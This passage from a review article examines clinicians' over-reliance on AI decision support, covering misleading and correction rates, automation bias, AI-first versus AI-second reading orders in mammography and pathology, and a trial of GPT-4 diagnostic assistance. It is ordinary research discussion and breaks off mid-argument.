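# Preventing over-reliance on clinical AI: which decisions clinicians should keep, and how to protect their judgement from AI advice

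## What over-reliance on clinical AI is and how it is measured

Over-reliance on clinical AI means accepting an AI system's wrong output when the clinician's own judgement, or a check, would have given the right answer. Clinicians now use software that proposes diagnoses, marks suspicious spots on scans and comments on treatment plans, and this software is sometimes wrong.

A dermatologist reads a short written case and picks the right answer. An AI system then shows her a different, wrong answer, with textbook or guideline passages underneath and the relevant sentences highlighted. She decides that the passages support the AI and changes her answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens by having 46 physicians answer 16 questions each, before and after seeing the AI's answer and citations.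 In 23 of the 736 decisions, the physician started out right, the AI was wrong, and the physician judged that at least one cited passage supported it. The physician dropped the right answer in 15 of those 23. In another 25 decisions, the physician also started out right and the AI was wrong, but the physician saw no support in the citations. The physician dropped the right answer in only 2 of those.

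Accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI, as 110 wrong answers became right and 23 right ones became wrong. Some of the gain may have come from considering the questions twice, since nobody answered them a second time without the AI for comparison.

### How the advice reaches a clinician

AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes clinicians moving from making decisions to reviewing AI output as "the final filter". The output they have to filter varies a good deal.

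On a scan, the AI's advice may be an outline around a possible tumour or a score for the whole image. On a hospital ward, it may be an alert that a patient is at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one such alert system, the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals ran before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later check on 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

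A large language model (LLM), an AI system that answers text with text, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can take a typed description of a patient and return a ranked list of diagnoses. Some tools give feedback only after the clinician has acted. AI Consult, which *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) evaluates in Kenya, rates a diagnosis or treatment green, yellow or red after the clinician enters it.

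Errors are easier to catch in some of these forms than in others. A radiologist can quickly recheck a spot circled on a scan, but checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. Sánchez hypothesizes that this is why AI has helped more reliably with scans than with open-ended diagnosis, though the trial behind the hypothesis did not test this.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

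Under-reliance is rejecting AI output when it is right and the clinician's own judgement is wrong. Over-reliance and under-reliance both describe what a clinician does, whereas trust is an attitude. A doctor can distrust a system and still follow its advice on a busy night.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three ways of labelling over-reliance. If a doctor and the AI both start out wrong and the doctor stays wrong, the older approach counts this as over-reliance. A newer one excludes it because nobody can tell whether the AI made any difference. A third uses the term "beneficial over-reliance" for a doctor who gives up a wrong answer for the AI's right one, which most people would call taking good advice. On the definition used here, the shared mistake counts as over-reliance only if a check would have exposed it.

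Under-reliance gets less attention. Guidance from Health Education England, then the training body of the National Health Service (NHS), lists its causes as alert fatigue after too many false alarms, general scepticism towards AI, and the habit of dismissing a recommendation because it contradicts a hunch (*Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, last reviewed in 2023). In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, 10 of 57 studies described over-reliance or related biases. The review also found that some clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust sharply after seeing the AI make a mistake.

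### Automation bias and anchoring

Two psychological mechanisms can produce over-reliance, and they call for different fixes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough independent checking. The idea comes from aviation research. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey is a standard source, and Goddard and colleagues reviewed the evidence from health care in 2012. Anchoring, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, is the tendency to keep later judgements close to the first answer seen. A doctor who checks diligently can still be anchored, because she starts her search from the number or diagnosis on the screen. Her own first impression can also anchor her, so that she gives too little weight to correct advice from the AI.

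Some researchers treat anchoring as one facet of automation bias, and a single decision can show both. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, once alone and, two weeks later, once with an AI's estimate in view. A common measure of anchoring in such tasks is the weight of advice:

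weight of advice = (final estimate − own estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − own estimate)

If a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, the AI estimates 40% and the pathologist's final estimate is 30%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. This is not in itself an error, since moving halfway towards independent, well-meant advice is often sensible. But one kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells to work. If the true figure is 15%, the pathologist was right at first that the sample had too few tumour cells, but now wrongly judges that it has enough, and the test may give a false negative. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own, and gave it more weight under time pressure. In about 7% of all estimates made with AI, pathologists switched from the correct side of the test's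 threshold to the wrong side after a wrong AI estimate.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

A clinician makes a commission error by following a wrong recommendation from an AI system, and an omission error by failing to act because the system gave no alert. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* traces this distinction to a 1997 analysis of automation by Parasuraman and Riley.

Omission errors are easy to overlook because the screen shows nothing to disagree with. Health Education England warns that clinicians under pressure may read the absence of a flag as a sign of low risk. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The drop is large, although the study was small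 and its test set was rich in AI errors. Requiring doctors to justify accepting a recommendation would not prevent such errors, because the AI made no recommendation for them to accept.

### The misleading rate and the correction rate

Overall accuracy hides over-reliance because the gains from good AI advice offset the losses from bad advice. Two rates measure these effects separately. The misleading rate is how often clinicians switch to the wrong answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. The correction rate is how often they switch to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Both derive from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), which calls the correction rate "relative AI reliance" and one minus the misleading rate "relative self-reliance".

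Here are 100 invented cases:

| Doctor alone | AI | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 62 | 62 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| **All** | | **100** | **80** | **20** |

The misleading rate is 4 out of 10, or 40%, and the correction rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The doctor got 72 cases right alone and 80 with the AI, because its advice led her to correct 12 wrong answers and abandon 4 right ones. A hospital that looked only at the rise from 72 to 80 would not learn that she gives up her correct answer in 40% of the cases where she is right and the AI is wrong. It would also not learn that blindly following the AI would have scored 82, and that a doctor who always knew whether to trust herself or the AI would have scored 92.

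Doctors' results on these measures vary widely between studies. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the correction rate was 64.3% (110 of 171) and the misleading rate 35.4% (17 of 48). In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were malignant. Their correction rate was 10% and their misleading rate 14.4% (82 of 569). Their accuracy rose by about one point, to 65%, with advice from an AI that was right 79% of the time. The studies differed in both task and scoring. Chanda's team used text questions with citations, while Küper's team used images and a sliding scale. Küper's team also counted any answer near the middle of the scale as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved towards correct AI advice without crossing the cut-off was still marked wrong.

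Other studies report how accuracy changes when the AI is wrong, which is a weaker measure. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, accuracy rose 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). Those falls look small partly because the average includes cases the reader had already got wrong, where accuracy could not fall. In the invented table, the AI is wrong in 18 cases, and the doctor's right answers on those cases drop from 10 to 6. Accuracy therefore falls by 22 points (4 of 18), while the misleading rate is 40% (4 of 10).

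### Why the unaided answer has to be on record

A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as the AI may have been misled by it, or may have made the same mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave a matching diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). In a comparison condition, where the AI ran in the background and nobody saw its suggestions, physicians still matched the wrong one in 19 of 47 (40.4%), so cases that mislead the AI can evidently mislead physicians too. The difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

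A comparison group like this measures the average effect of the advice, but it cannot identify which doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one. To identify them, researchers need each person to answer both before and after seeing the advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 use some version of this design.

The design creates an AI-second workflow because it asks for an independent impression, meaning the clinician's own assessment recorded before seeing any AI output on the case. Many tools in practice are AI-first and show their answer before the clinician has settled on one. Most published rates of AI misleading clinicians therefore come from the workflow that reformers hope will protect doctors. Rosbach and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving two weeks between readings, but the gap added some noise because a pathologist's estimates can drift over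 two weeks even without AI.

### What planted errors can and cannot tell

AI systems good enough to deploy may make few mistakes in a short experiment. Chanda and colleagues relied on their system's own mistakes, which left them 48 decisions from which to estimate how often it misled clinicians (95% confidence interval about 22% to 49%). Researchers who want more precise estimates plant errors. Küper's team made the AI wrong on 5 of 24 images. In a mammography experiment, Dratsch and colleagues made the AI's first ten suggestions correct to build its credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

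Such experiments show that clinicians are susceptible to wrong AI advice, but not how many patients a hospital should expect to be harmed, because that depends on how often the AI is wrong in a case the doctor would have got right. In Chanda's study, a misleading rate of 35% amounted to 17 of 736 decisions, or 2.3%. If the AI had made half as many errors and the physicians had behaved the same way, the 2.3% would have halved and the 35% would not have changed. Real AI errors also tend to occur in hard cases. Working alone, Chanda's physicians were right in 52% of the cases the AI got wrong and 73% of those it got right, so the AI's errors had fewer correct answers to overturn. Errors planted in an experiment may not be concentrated in hard cases in this way.

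The misleading rate for rare errors could be higher in a real clinic than in the laboratory. A reader who meets a mistake in almost every third case has more reason to be suspicious than one who has seen a thousand correct outputs in a row, and AHRQ notes that people monitor highly reliable systems less well over time. Evidence from practice is thin so far. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article which reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, has received its first claims with AI as a possible factor.

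### Two remedies

One proposed remedy is to name the decisions that must stay with a clinician. A retained decision is one that a clinician must make under a law, professional rule or hospital policy, whereas a delegated decision takes effect on the AI's output without a clinician judging that case. Retaining a decision does little to improve the quality of the judgement. In Chanda's study, physicians had full control of the final answer in all 17 cases where the AI's advice led them to abandon a correct one.

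The other remedy is to change how and when the advice appears. People interviewed for Health Education England's guidance proposed withholding the AI's output until the clinician has formed and recorded an opinion, then having the clinician record whether the output changed it. This might also guard against deskilling, the loss of a skill one had. But the same guidance warns that clinicians can more easily reject correct advice when it arrives late. The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues all answered before they saw the AI's advice, and they kept 1,245 of the 1,384 wrong answers that it could have corrected. The study had no AI-first group for comparison, so we can't tell how much of this was due to the order.

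## Reading scans: AI shown before or after the specialist's own reading

Breast screening had an "impression first" rule long before modern AI. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the ImageChecker, the first computer-aided detection (CAD) system for mammograms. The software marked possible masses and clusters of calcium specks. Under its label, it was a second reader, so the radiologist was to read the whole mammogram unaided, then switch on the marks and look again at the marked places.

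It made sense for radiologists to search the image before seeing the software's marks, because the software missed some cancers and a radiologist who saw the marks first might search only the marked places. Nearly all the marks were also false alarms, since only about one screened woman in 200 has breast cancer. If a radiologist searched the whole image first and kept every suspicious finding of her own, marked or not, the marks could in principle only add to the cancers she found.

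In practice, CAD added little. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues compared about 500,000 American screening mammograms read with CAD and about 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 85.3% of the cancers with CAD and 87.3% without. The records showed whether a radiologist had used CAD but not when she switched the marks on, so the result doesn't prove that the second-reader order failed. It does show that specifying a sensible reading order on the label doesn't guarantee better reading.

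### What committing first does to good advice

The best-known modern test of this idea is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Its 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to swap to cut the carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to commit to their own answer first, wait for the suggestion, or click to ask for it. These "cognitive forcing" designs reduced over-reliance, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. The main result pools the three designs, so it isn't evidence for committing first in particular, and none of the participants were clinicians.

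In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked nineteen veterinary radiologists to look for abnormalities on animals' X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings together with the image, and others saw them only after submitting a provisional diagnosis. According to the summary in *If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023), the radiologists who gave a provisional diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, found it less helpful, and took no longer over the task.

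Less agreement with the AI is good only when the AI is wrong, but Fogliato and colleagues reported that agreement fell whether or not its advice was accurate. When radiologists who had committed to their own reading first disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. So committing first made them rely less on the AI, but it didn't make them better at telling its good advice from its bad.

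Whether writing down their own answer before seeing the AI's helps specialists' patients depends on who is usually right when the two disagree. In an invented example, a radiologist's own answer would differ from the AI's in 30 cases, with the AI right in 20 and the radiologist right in 10. If she sees the AI's answer first, she agrees with it in 12 of the 20 and 4 of the 10. Suppose that writing down her own answer first cuts her agreement by a quarter in both groups. She then makes one fewer error by following bad advice but misses three corrections. With an AI this good, the practice would help patients only if it reduced her agreement with wrong advice by a much larger proportion than her agreement with right advice.

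If the AI were weaker, and right in only 10 of the 30 cases while she was right in 20, the same across-the-board caution would help her. A hospital therefore can't judge the rule without knowing how its radiologists and its AI compare on the cases where they disagree, which is a narrower question than how accurate each is overall.

### How far a wrong suggestion moves a radiologist

The case for some kind of protection is strong, and much of it rests on *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale on which 1 means nothing found and 5 means very probably cancer. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI, but the researchers had chosen all the suggestions themselves, including the 12 wrong ones.

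| Radiologists' experience | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 60-point gap in the first row combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The two columns cover different mammograms, and Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, notes that the researchers had no readings without AI for comparison, so the two effects can't be separated. If inexperienced radiologists would have graded 60% of these mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40, which would still be a very large harm. Sánchez classes evidence from simulated reading experiments like this one as a signal to follow up rather than a demonstrated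 effect.

A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does have the missing comparison. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's blood vessels) on 20 scans, with and without AI. In some scans, the AI flagged a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

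Experience helped in both studies, but by very different amounts. The AI didn't sway the very experienced readers in the aneurysm study, while those reading mammograms still chose the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The tasks differ, and each group of aneurysm readers produced only 30 readings of misleading scans, so these results are a poor basis for hospitals to assume that very experienced readers are safe.

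Wrong AI advice can also affect readers before they judge a scan, by changing where they look. In the eye-tracking study, breast-screening readers found far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they saw its prompts than when they didn't. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they were also less likely to fix their eyes on these cancers and looked at them for less time. The readers met AI errors often, as Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, counts 14 false negatives and 14 false positives in the test set.

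The best argument for the old second-reader order is that a radiologist who hasn't yet seen the AI's marks can't skip part of an image because the AI left it unmarked. This argument applies to the search for abnormalities, but it applies much less to what happens once she has found a lump, judged it probably harmless, and then learns that the AI disagrees.

Dratsch suggested other safeguards to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). He said that an AI could show the probability of each of its outputs, that users could learn how the system reaches them, and that it helps if users feel accountable for their own decisions.

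### The same radiologists, both orders

Pesapane and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders in *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, published in European Radiology. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, six breast radiologists, two each with low, medium and high experience, read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read them first unaided, then with an AI's recommended category, and finally with the category plus a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image most influenced the AI's output.

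The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category without telling the radiologists. An error of one category is believable, but its effect on the patient varies. Moving a mammogram from category 3 to category 4 usually means a biopsy instead of a follow-up scan, while moving it from 1 to 2 changes nothing for the patient.

The radiologists saw the AI's recommendation before reading some cases and after reading others. The researchers counted how often the radiologists followed the altered recommendation when they saw it first, and how often they abandoned a correct reading to follow it when they saw it afterwards.

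| | AI-first | AI-second |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 61 of 180 (33.9%) |
| Recommendation and heatmap | 32 of 180 (17.8%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Reading the scan before seeing the AI's advice made a difference of four cases in 180 without heatmaps and one in 180 with them. The pattern hardly varied with experience. With the recommendation alone, the rate for the least experienced pair was 41.7% when the AI came first and 38.3% when it came second, a difference of two cases out of 60 altered ones. For the most experienced pair, the rates were 30.0% and 28.3%, a difference of one case in 60.

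A study this small could miss a real benefit. If every reading is treated as independent, the data are consistent with showing the AI's advice second being anywhere from about 12 points better to about 8 points worse than showing it first. The true range is wider because there were only six readers. The result therefore rules out a large effect of order in this task, such as halving the error rate, but not a moderate one.

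The two percentages also measure slightly different things. Radiologists who read first can abandon a correct reading only if they made one. Without AI, these radiologists were right on 86.2% of the mammograms whose AI recommendations the researchers hadn't altered. If their first readings were about as good on those with altered recommendations, they abandoned 61 of roughly 155 correct readings, or about 39%. In the AI-first cases, a radiologist who chose the altered category might have chosen it without the AI, and excluding such cases would lower the 36.1%. If both rates were measured the same way, the small advantage of reading first could disappear or reverse.

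The experiment also leaves largely untested the strongest argument for reading first, which is that it protects the radiologist's search. An altered category may lead her to change how worried she is about a finding, usually one she can see, but it rarely causes her to overlook a cancer the way a missing mark can. The eye-tracking study didn't compare AI prompts shown before an unaided search with the same prompts shown after one. Reading first might therefore help a lot with searching even if it does little for grading.

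### Whether the heatmaps deserve the credit

The heatmaps appear to have had a far larger effect than whether the AI came first or second. With them, the number of misled readings fell by 33 in the AI-first cases and by 30 in the AI-second cases. In the researchers' adjusted models, the odds of being misled with heatmaps were 0.56 times the odds without them for AI-first and 0.61 times for AI-second. The raw counts give about 0.38 and 0.41, so the adjustment removed a fair part of the apparent benefit.

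But the heatmaps always came in the third round, after the radiologists had seen every mammogram twice and worked through 200 recommendations, 60 of them altered. They may have remembered some of the images, become faster and more confident at grading them, or stopped trusting an AI that was so often off by one grade. Any of these would lower the number of misled readings even if the heatmaps had no effect.

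In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that they, too, can't separate the AI's effect from that of looking twice, because no group did the second reading without AI. Ten radiology residents graded 223 breasts unaided, then graded them again four weeks later with a commercial AI's output and their own earlier answers in view. They changed 216 of 2,230 grades. Of the breasts that two experts had graded 4 or higher, the share that the residents also graded 4 or higher rose from 72.0% to 82.3%.

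The halving in Pesapane's study, from 36% to 18%, seems large for practice alone. A month is a long time to remember 200 mammograms, and nobody told the radiologists which recommendations were wrong. The least experienced pair improved most, from 41.7% to 20.0% in the AI-first cases. This fits the idea that heatmaps help people who need help, but juniors also have the most to gain from practice. Giving half the radiologists the heatmaps in the second round and the plain recommendations in the third would have separated the effect of the heatmaps from the effect of practice.

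A further reason for caution is that the researchers created the errors by altering the AI's recommendation after it had analysed the image. If the heatmap still reflected the original analysis, the radiologist could have seen a brightly coloured lump next to a reassuring category and noticed the mismatch. A genuine error gives no such clue when the heatmap and the category share the same mistake. For example, an AI that mistakes a harmless fold of tissue for a tumour will probably highlight the fold on the heatmap.

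Even in this favourable setting, the radiologists made errors on more than one in six altered cases when they had the heatmaps. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the researchers suggested that radiologists may misread the colours, give the AI's confidence too much weight when the image is ambiguous, or fall back on shortcuts under time pressure. The mammography result alone is too fragile to show whether explanations protect doctors in other settings.

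### The case for a documented first reading

Pesapane and colleagues conclude that a safer workflow may need radiologists to read the scan unaided and record their impression before seeing the AI's output. They would also add training on how AI typically fails and teaching based on cases where radiologist and AI disagreed.

Their own AI-second cases come close to testing the first part of that proposal. The radiologists read the mammogram unaided, and the researchers must have recorded that reading to be able to count the revisions. In about a third of the cases where the radiologists changed their reading after seeing the AI's advice, they dropped a correct one. These numbers offer little evidence that reading first keeps radiologists from abandoning correct readings.

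The record is still worth keeping because a hospital can use it to work out its own misleading and correction rates, and to collect the disagreements that the proposed teaching would need. There was no such record for CAD, so even after more than 600,000 mammograms, researchers couldn't say whether radiologists had read the images before switching on the marks. Pesapane and colleagues suspect that radiologists relied too much on those marks and second-guessed correct first readings, and that this contributed to CAD's failure more than people recognised at the time.

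So a documented first reading is better supported as a way to measure over-reliance than as a way to reduce it. This study gives hospitals little reason to assume that adding an on-screen box for the first reading will protect their radiologists from over-reliance.

The evidence is also too narrow to reject the rule everywhere. The Milan study had six radiologists at one centre, half of the mammograms showed cancer, and the AI was wrong far more often than any system a hospital would buy. Radiologists might be either more or less willing to change their first readings if the AI were rarely wrong. The order may also have a different effect on diagnosis from a written history, where a doctor and a chatbot can each produce a list of possibilities.

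### Reading against the clock

The effect of wrong advice looks smaller when the errors are a working AI's own rather than planted. In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists used a system that was highly accurate on about half of the tissue images and made substantial errors on the rest. In 560 estimates made with the AI's help, they crossed the 25% threshold to the AI's side only 67 times. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and introduced one in the other 38, which are the 7% of AI-assisted estimates mentioned earlier. The percentage would be higher if it counted only cases where the pathologist's own estimate was correct and the AI's was wrong.

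The AI brought the pathologists' estimates closer to the truth on average. But around the threshold for whether a sample is fit for DNA testing, the switches towards the AI did slightly more harm than good. The difference between 38 and 29 could easily be chance, but it is still a warning that a smaller average error doesn't guarantee better decisions.

For half the images, Rosbach and colleagues gave the pathologists a ten-second countdown. The AI led them to cross to the wrong side 19 times in 280 both with and without the countdown, but their mistakes were larger with it. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without. Time pressure alone explains little of that gap, since the countdown added less than two points to the average error on images read without AI. The size of the effect is very uncertain because there were only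 19 such cases in each condition.

More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, as did those who had felt surer of their unaided estimates. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists who rely less on the AI also follow less of its good advice. They note, too, that their countdown poorly reproduced the pressure of real work, which comes from the number of cases waiting.

Bach and colleagues studied that kind of pressure at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark, where eye specialists check people with diabetes for retinal damage. Each patient has ten photographs taken, and the specialist must finish within an hour because the patient is waiting for the result. An AI labels each photograph green, yellow or red according to how many tiny bulges and bleeds it finds. The researchers interviewed seven specialists and watched three of them work.

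When the AI had labelled every photograph green, the specialists spent about 5 seconds on each instead of about 15, which saves more than a minute and a half per patient over ten photographs. But they looked least carefully where the AI had found nothing, and the AI checked for only two signs of disease. One specialist recalled that the system had labelled a photograph green when it showed a large tumour. Another criticised the AI and said the colours didn't matter to him, then added that he went through all-green sets quickly.

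Bach and colleagues then built a prototype that hid the colours until the specialist had entered a diagnosis. Specialists who reported an abnormality had to type a justification. If a specialist found nothing but the AI found something, the prototype showed the AI's finding so that the specialist could look again. Bach and colleagues showed the prototype to six specialists, five of whom had also taken part in the interviews.

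Two of the six objected that without the colours they would have to examine every photograph as if it were new. One of the two still thought that hiding the colours would make her more accurate, and she called the prototype the best way to work if time were unlimited. The other four didn't mind losing the colours, mostly because they ignored the AI or looked at it only after finishing their own reading. The rule would therefore mainly change how the two objectors work.

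That also helps to explain why Fogliato's veterinary radiologists lost no time by committing to their own reading first. The experiment required them to give a diagnosis for every X-ray, whichever order they worked in. The Danish specialists saved time by looking less, and a compulsory first reading would remove that saving. A hospital that bought an AI to get through more patients would therefore lose part of the benefit it paid for. Some screening programmes instead use AI to select which mammograms get less human attention.

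The specialists liked the last part of the prototype better. This was a prompt to look again, shown only when they had found nothing and the AI had found something. Four of the six thought it would help most to stop them missing things. It adds no time for the many patients whom both specialist and AI consider healthy. But it depends on the specialist having read the photographs properly first, and it can't help when both have missed the same tumour. Some specialists disliked feeling that a system they considered less competent was checking their work. Bach and colleagues recorded opinions about the prototype but didn't measure whether it improved accuracy.

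As a compromise, they suggest switching such safeguards on from time to time rather than for every patient. One specialist liked being made to think for himself now and then during a long session. Periodic first readings would take a fraction of the time, and if the software chose the patients at random, the hospital would also get a fair sample of what its specialists see without the AI. But a specialist might read carefully only when the colours are hidden and go back to spending five seconds on each photograph the rest of the time.

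## Diagnosis with a language model: whether doctor or AI goes first

Researchers can also vary who goes first when a doctor and a chatbot diagnose from a written history. One early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), left the order to the doctors. Fifty US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use ChatGPT (then running GPT-4). The physicians with ChatGPT scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT scored 92% when the researchers gave it the cases directly.

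The doctors gained almost nothing from using a tool that outscored them. Goh and colleagues thought poor prompting might be part of the reason. Some of the same researchers then built a system that handled the prompting, and tested whether it mattered who answered first, the doctor or the AI.

### How the trial worked

For *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues recruited 70 US physicians between December 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 39 were residents, who are still in specialist training, and 31 were fully trained. Almost all worked in internal medicine. They joined supervised online sessions and had an hour for the same six vignettes that Goh's team had used. The vignettes describe real patients and are unpublished, so they are unlikely to have been in GPT-4's training data. The researchers customised GPT-4 using only written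 instructions.

The 27 physicians in the AI-first group began each case by pasting it into the system. It returned five diagnoses, ranked by likelihood, and seven suggested next steps, which the physicians could use when writing their answers. The 43 physicians in the AI-second group first wrote full answers with help from ordinary sources such as Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its response, and kept or revised their answers.

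The system could also produce a "synthesis view", a table that marked each candidate diagnosis as the doctor's, the AI's or both, with a short critique of the evidence for and against it. The AI-second group saw this table straight after the AI's recommendations, while the AI-first group had to ask for it. The groups therefore differed in more than whether the doctor or the AI answered first.

Two physicians, who didn't know who had written each answer, graded it out of 19 points:

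| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings that support each diagnosis | 6 |
| Findings that count against each diagnosis | 6 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps, such as tests | 2 |

A doctor who argued well for three plausible diagnoses, then chose the wrong one but ordered the right tests, could in principle score 17 out of 19 on this scale. A score of 85% therefore doesn't mean that the doctor diagnosed 85% of patients correctly. The last four points, which Everett and colleagues call "clinically actionable", relate most closely to what happens to a patient.

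No separate group worked without AI, so the unaided baseline was the first answers that the AI-second group wrote before consulting the system. This allows a direct before-and-after comparison, since the same doctors answered the same cases, but some of the improvement may come from looking twice. Doctors who expect help may also put less effort into their first answers. There is little sign of that in this trial, because the first answers averaged 75%, close to the median of 74% for doctors without ChatGPT on the same cases in Goh's trial.

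### What changed with the order

| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| AI-second group, before seeing the AI's answer | 75% |
| AI-second group, final answers | 82% |
| AI-first group, final answers | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Everett and colleagues report the AI's own score as 87% in their results and 90% in their abstract. The 87% is a mean, like the other scores in the table, and the 90% appears to be the median, 89.5%, rounded up. Both come from 30 answers the system gave in the AI-first group before any doctor had contributed. On either figure, the doctors with AI did about as well as the AI alone.

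The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher than the AI-second group, with a 95% confidence interval running from 1.7 points in favour of AI-second to 7.6 in favour of AI-first. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could not reliably detect one this small. Given this interval, having doctors answer first is unlikely to have raised the overall score on these cases by more than about two points, and may have lowered it by several.

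The gap was wider on the clinically actionable part, where the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16), or about a third of a point out of four. This result is less certain than it looks, because it was one of several secondary comparisons and the test treated every case as independent, although each doctor had contributed three or four. Still, it is some evidence against requiring doctors to form their own impression first, for the decisions that such a rule is meant to protect.

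In the AI-second group, the actionable score rose after the AI's advice in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). The rises totalled 102 points and the falls 13. Eleven of the 12 falls were by a single point. The 8% is the rate at which doctors scored lower after consulting the AI, for whatever reason. Everett and colleagues don't report whether the AI was wrong in those 12 cases, so we can't tell how often it misled doctors.

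The researchers attribute the gains to the customised system, because GPT-4 on its own performed about equally well in both trials but only the customised version helped doctors. This is plausible, though the doctors in the second trial were also different and had more experience with chatbots.

### Why an accurate AI favours going first

The misleading and correction rates make it possible to work out how much a doctor gains from an AI. If *c* is the share of cases she would get right alone, then:

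team accuracy = *c* − P(doctor right, AI wrong) × misleading rate + P(doctor wrong, AI right) × correction rate

Here P means the share of all cases that are of that kind. For example, a hypothetical doctor might be right in 75% of cases, with a misleading rate of 1/3 and a correction rate of 1/2. If the AI is right in 90% of cases and its errors are independent of hers, she is right and the AI wrong in 7.5% of cases, and wrong advice lowers her accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. She is wrong and the AI right in 22.5% of cases, and correct advice raises her accuracy by 11.25 points. Overall, her accuracy rises to about 84%.

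If the AI is right only 60% of the time and she behaves the same way, she loses 10 percentage points and gains 7.5, so her accuracy drops to 72.5%. Her accuracy stays the same when the AI is right in two thirds of cases.

The break-even point is much lower for a doctor who struggles with the cases. If she were right in only 35% of them, an AI that was right more than about 26% of the time would help her. This is why an AI can be useful for rare diseases even when it is often wrong.

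The formula fits real data fairly well. For the study by Chanda and colleagues, it predicts an accuracy of 83.4% with the AI, and the physicians reached 82.6%. The 0.8-point difference comes from six cases in which physicians dropped a correct answer even though the AI agreed with it, which the formula doesn't account for.

Suppose that answering first makes the invented doctor more resistant to all advice, but especially to bad advice. Her misleading rate halves, from 1/3 to 1/6, while her correction rate falls by a quarter, from 1/2 to 3/8. This assumption is generous to answering first, because Fogliato's veterinary radiologists became less likely to agree with the AI whether or not it was right.

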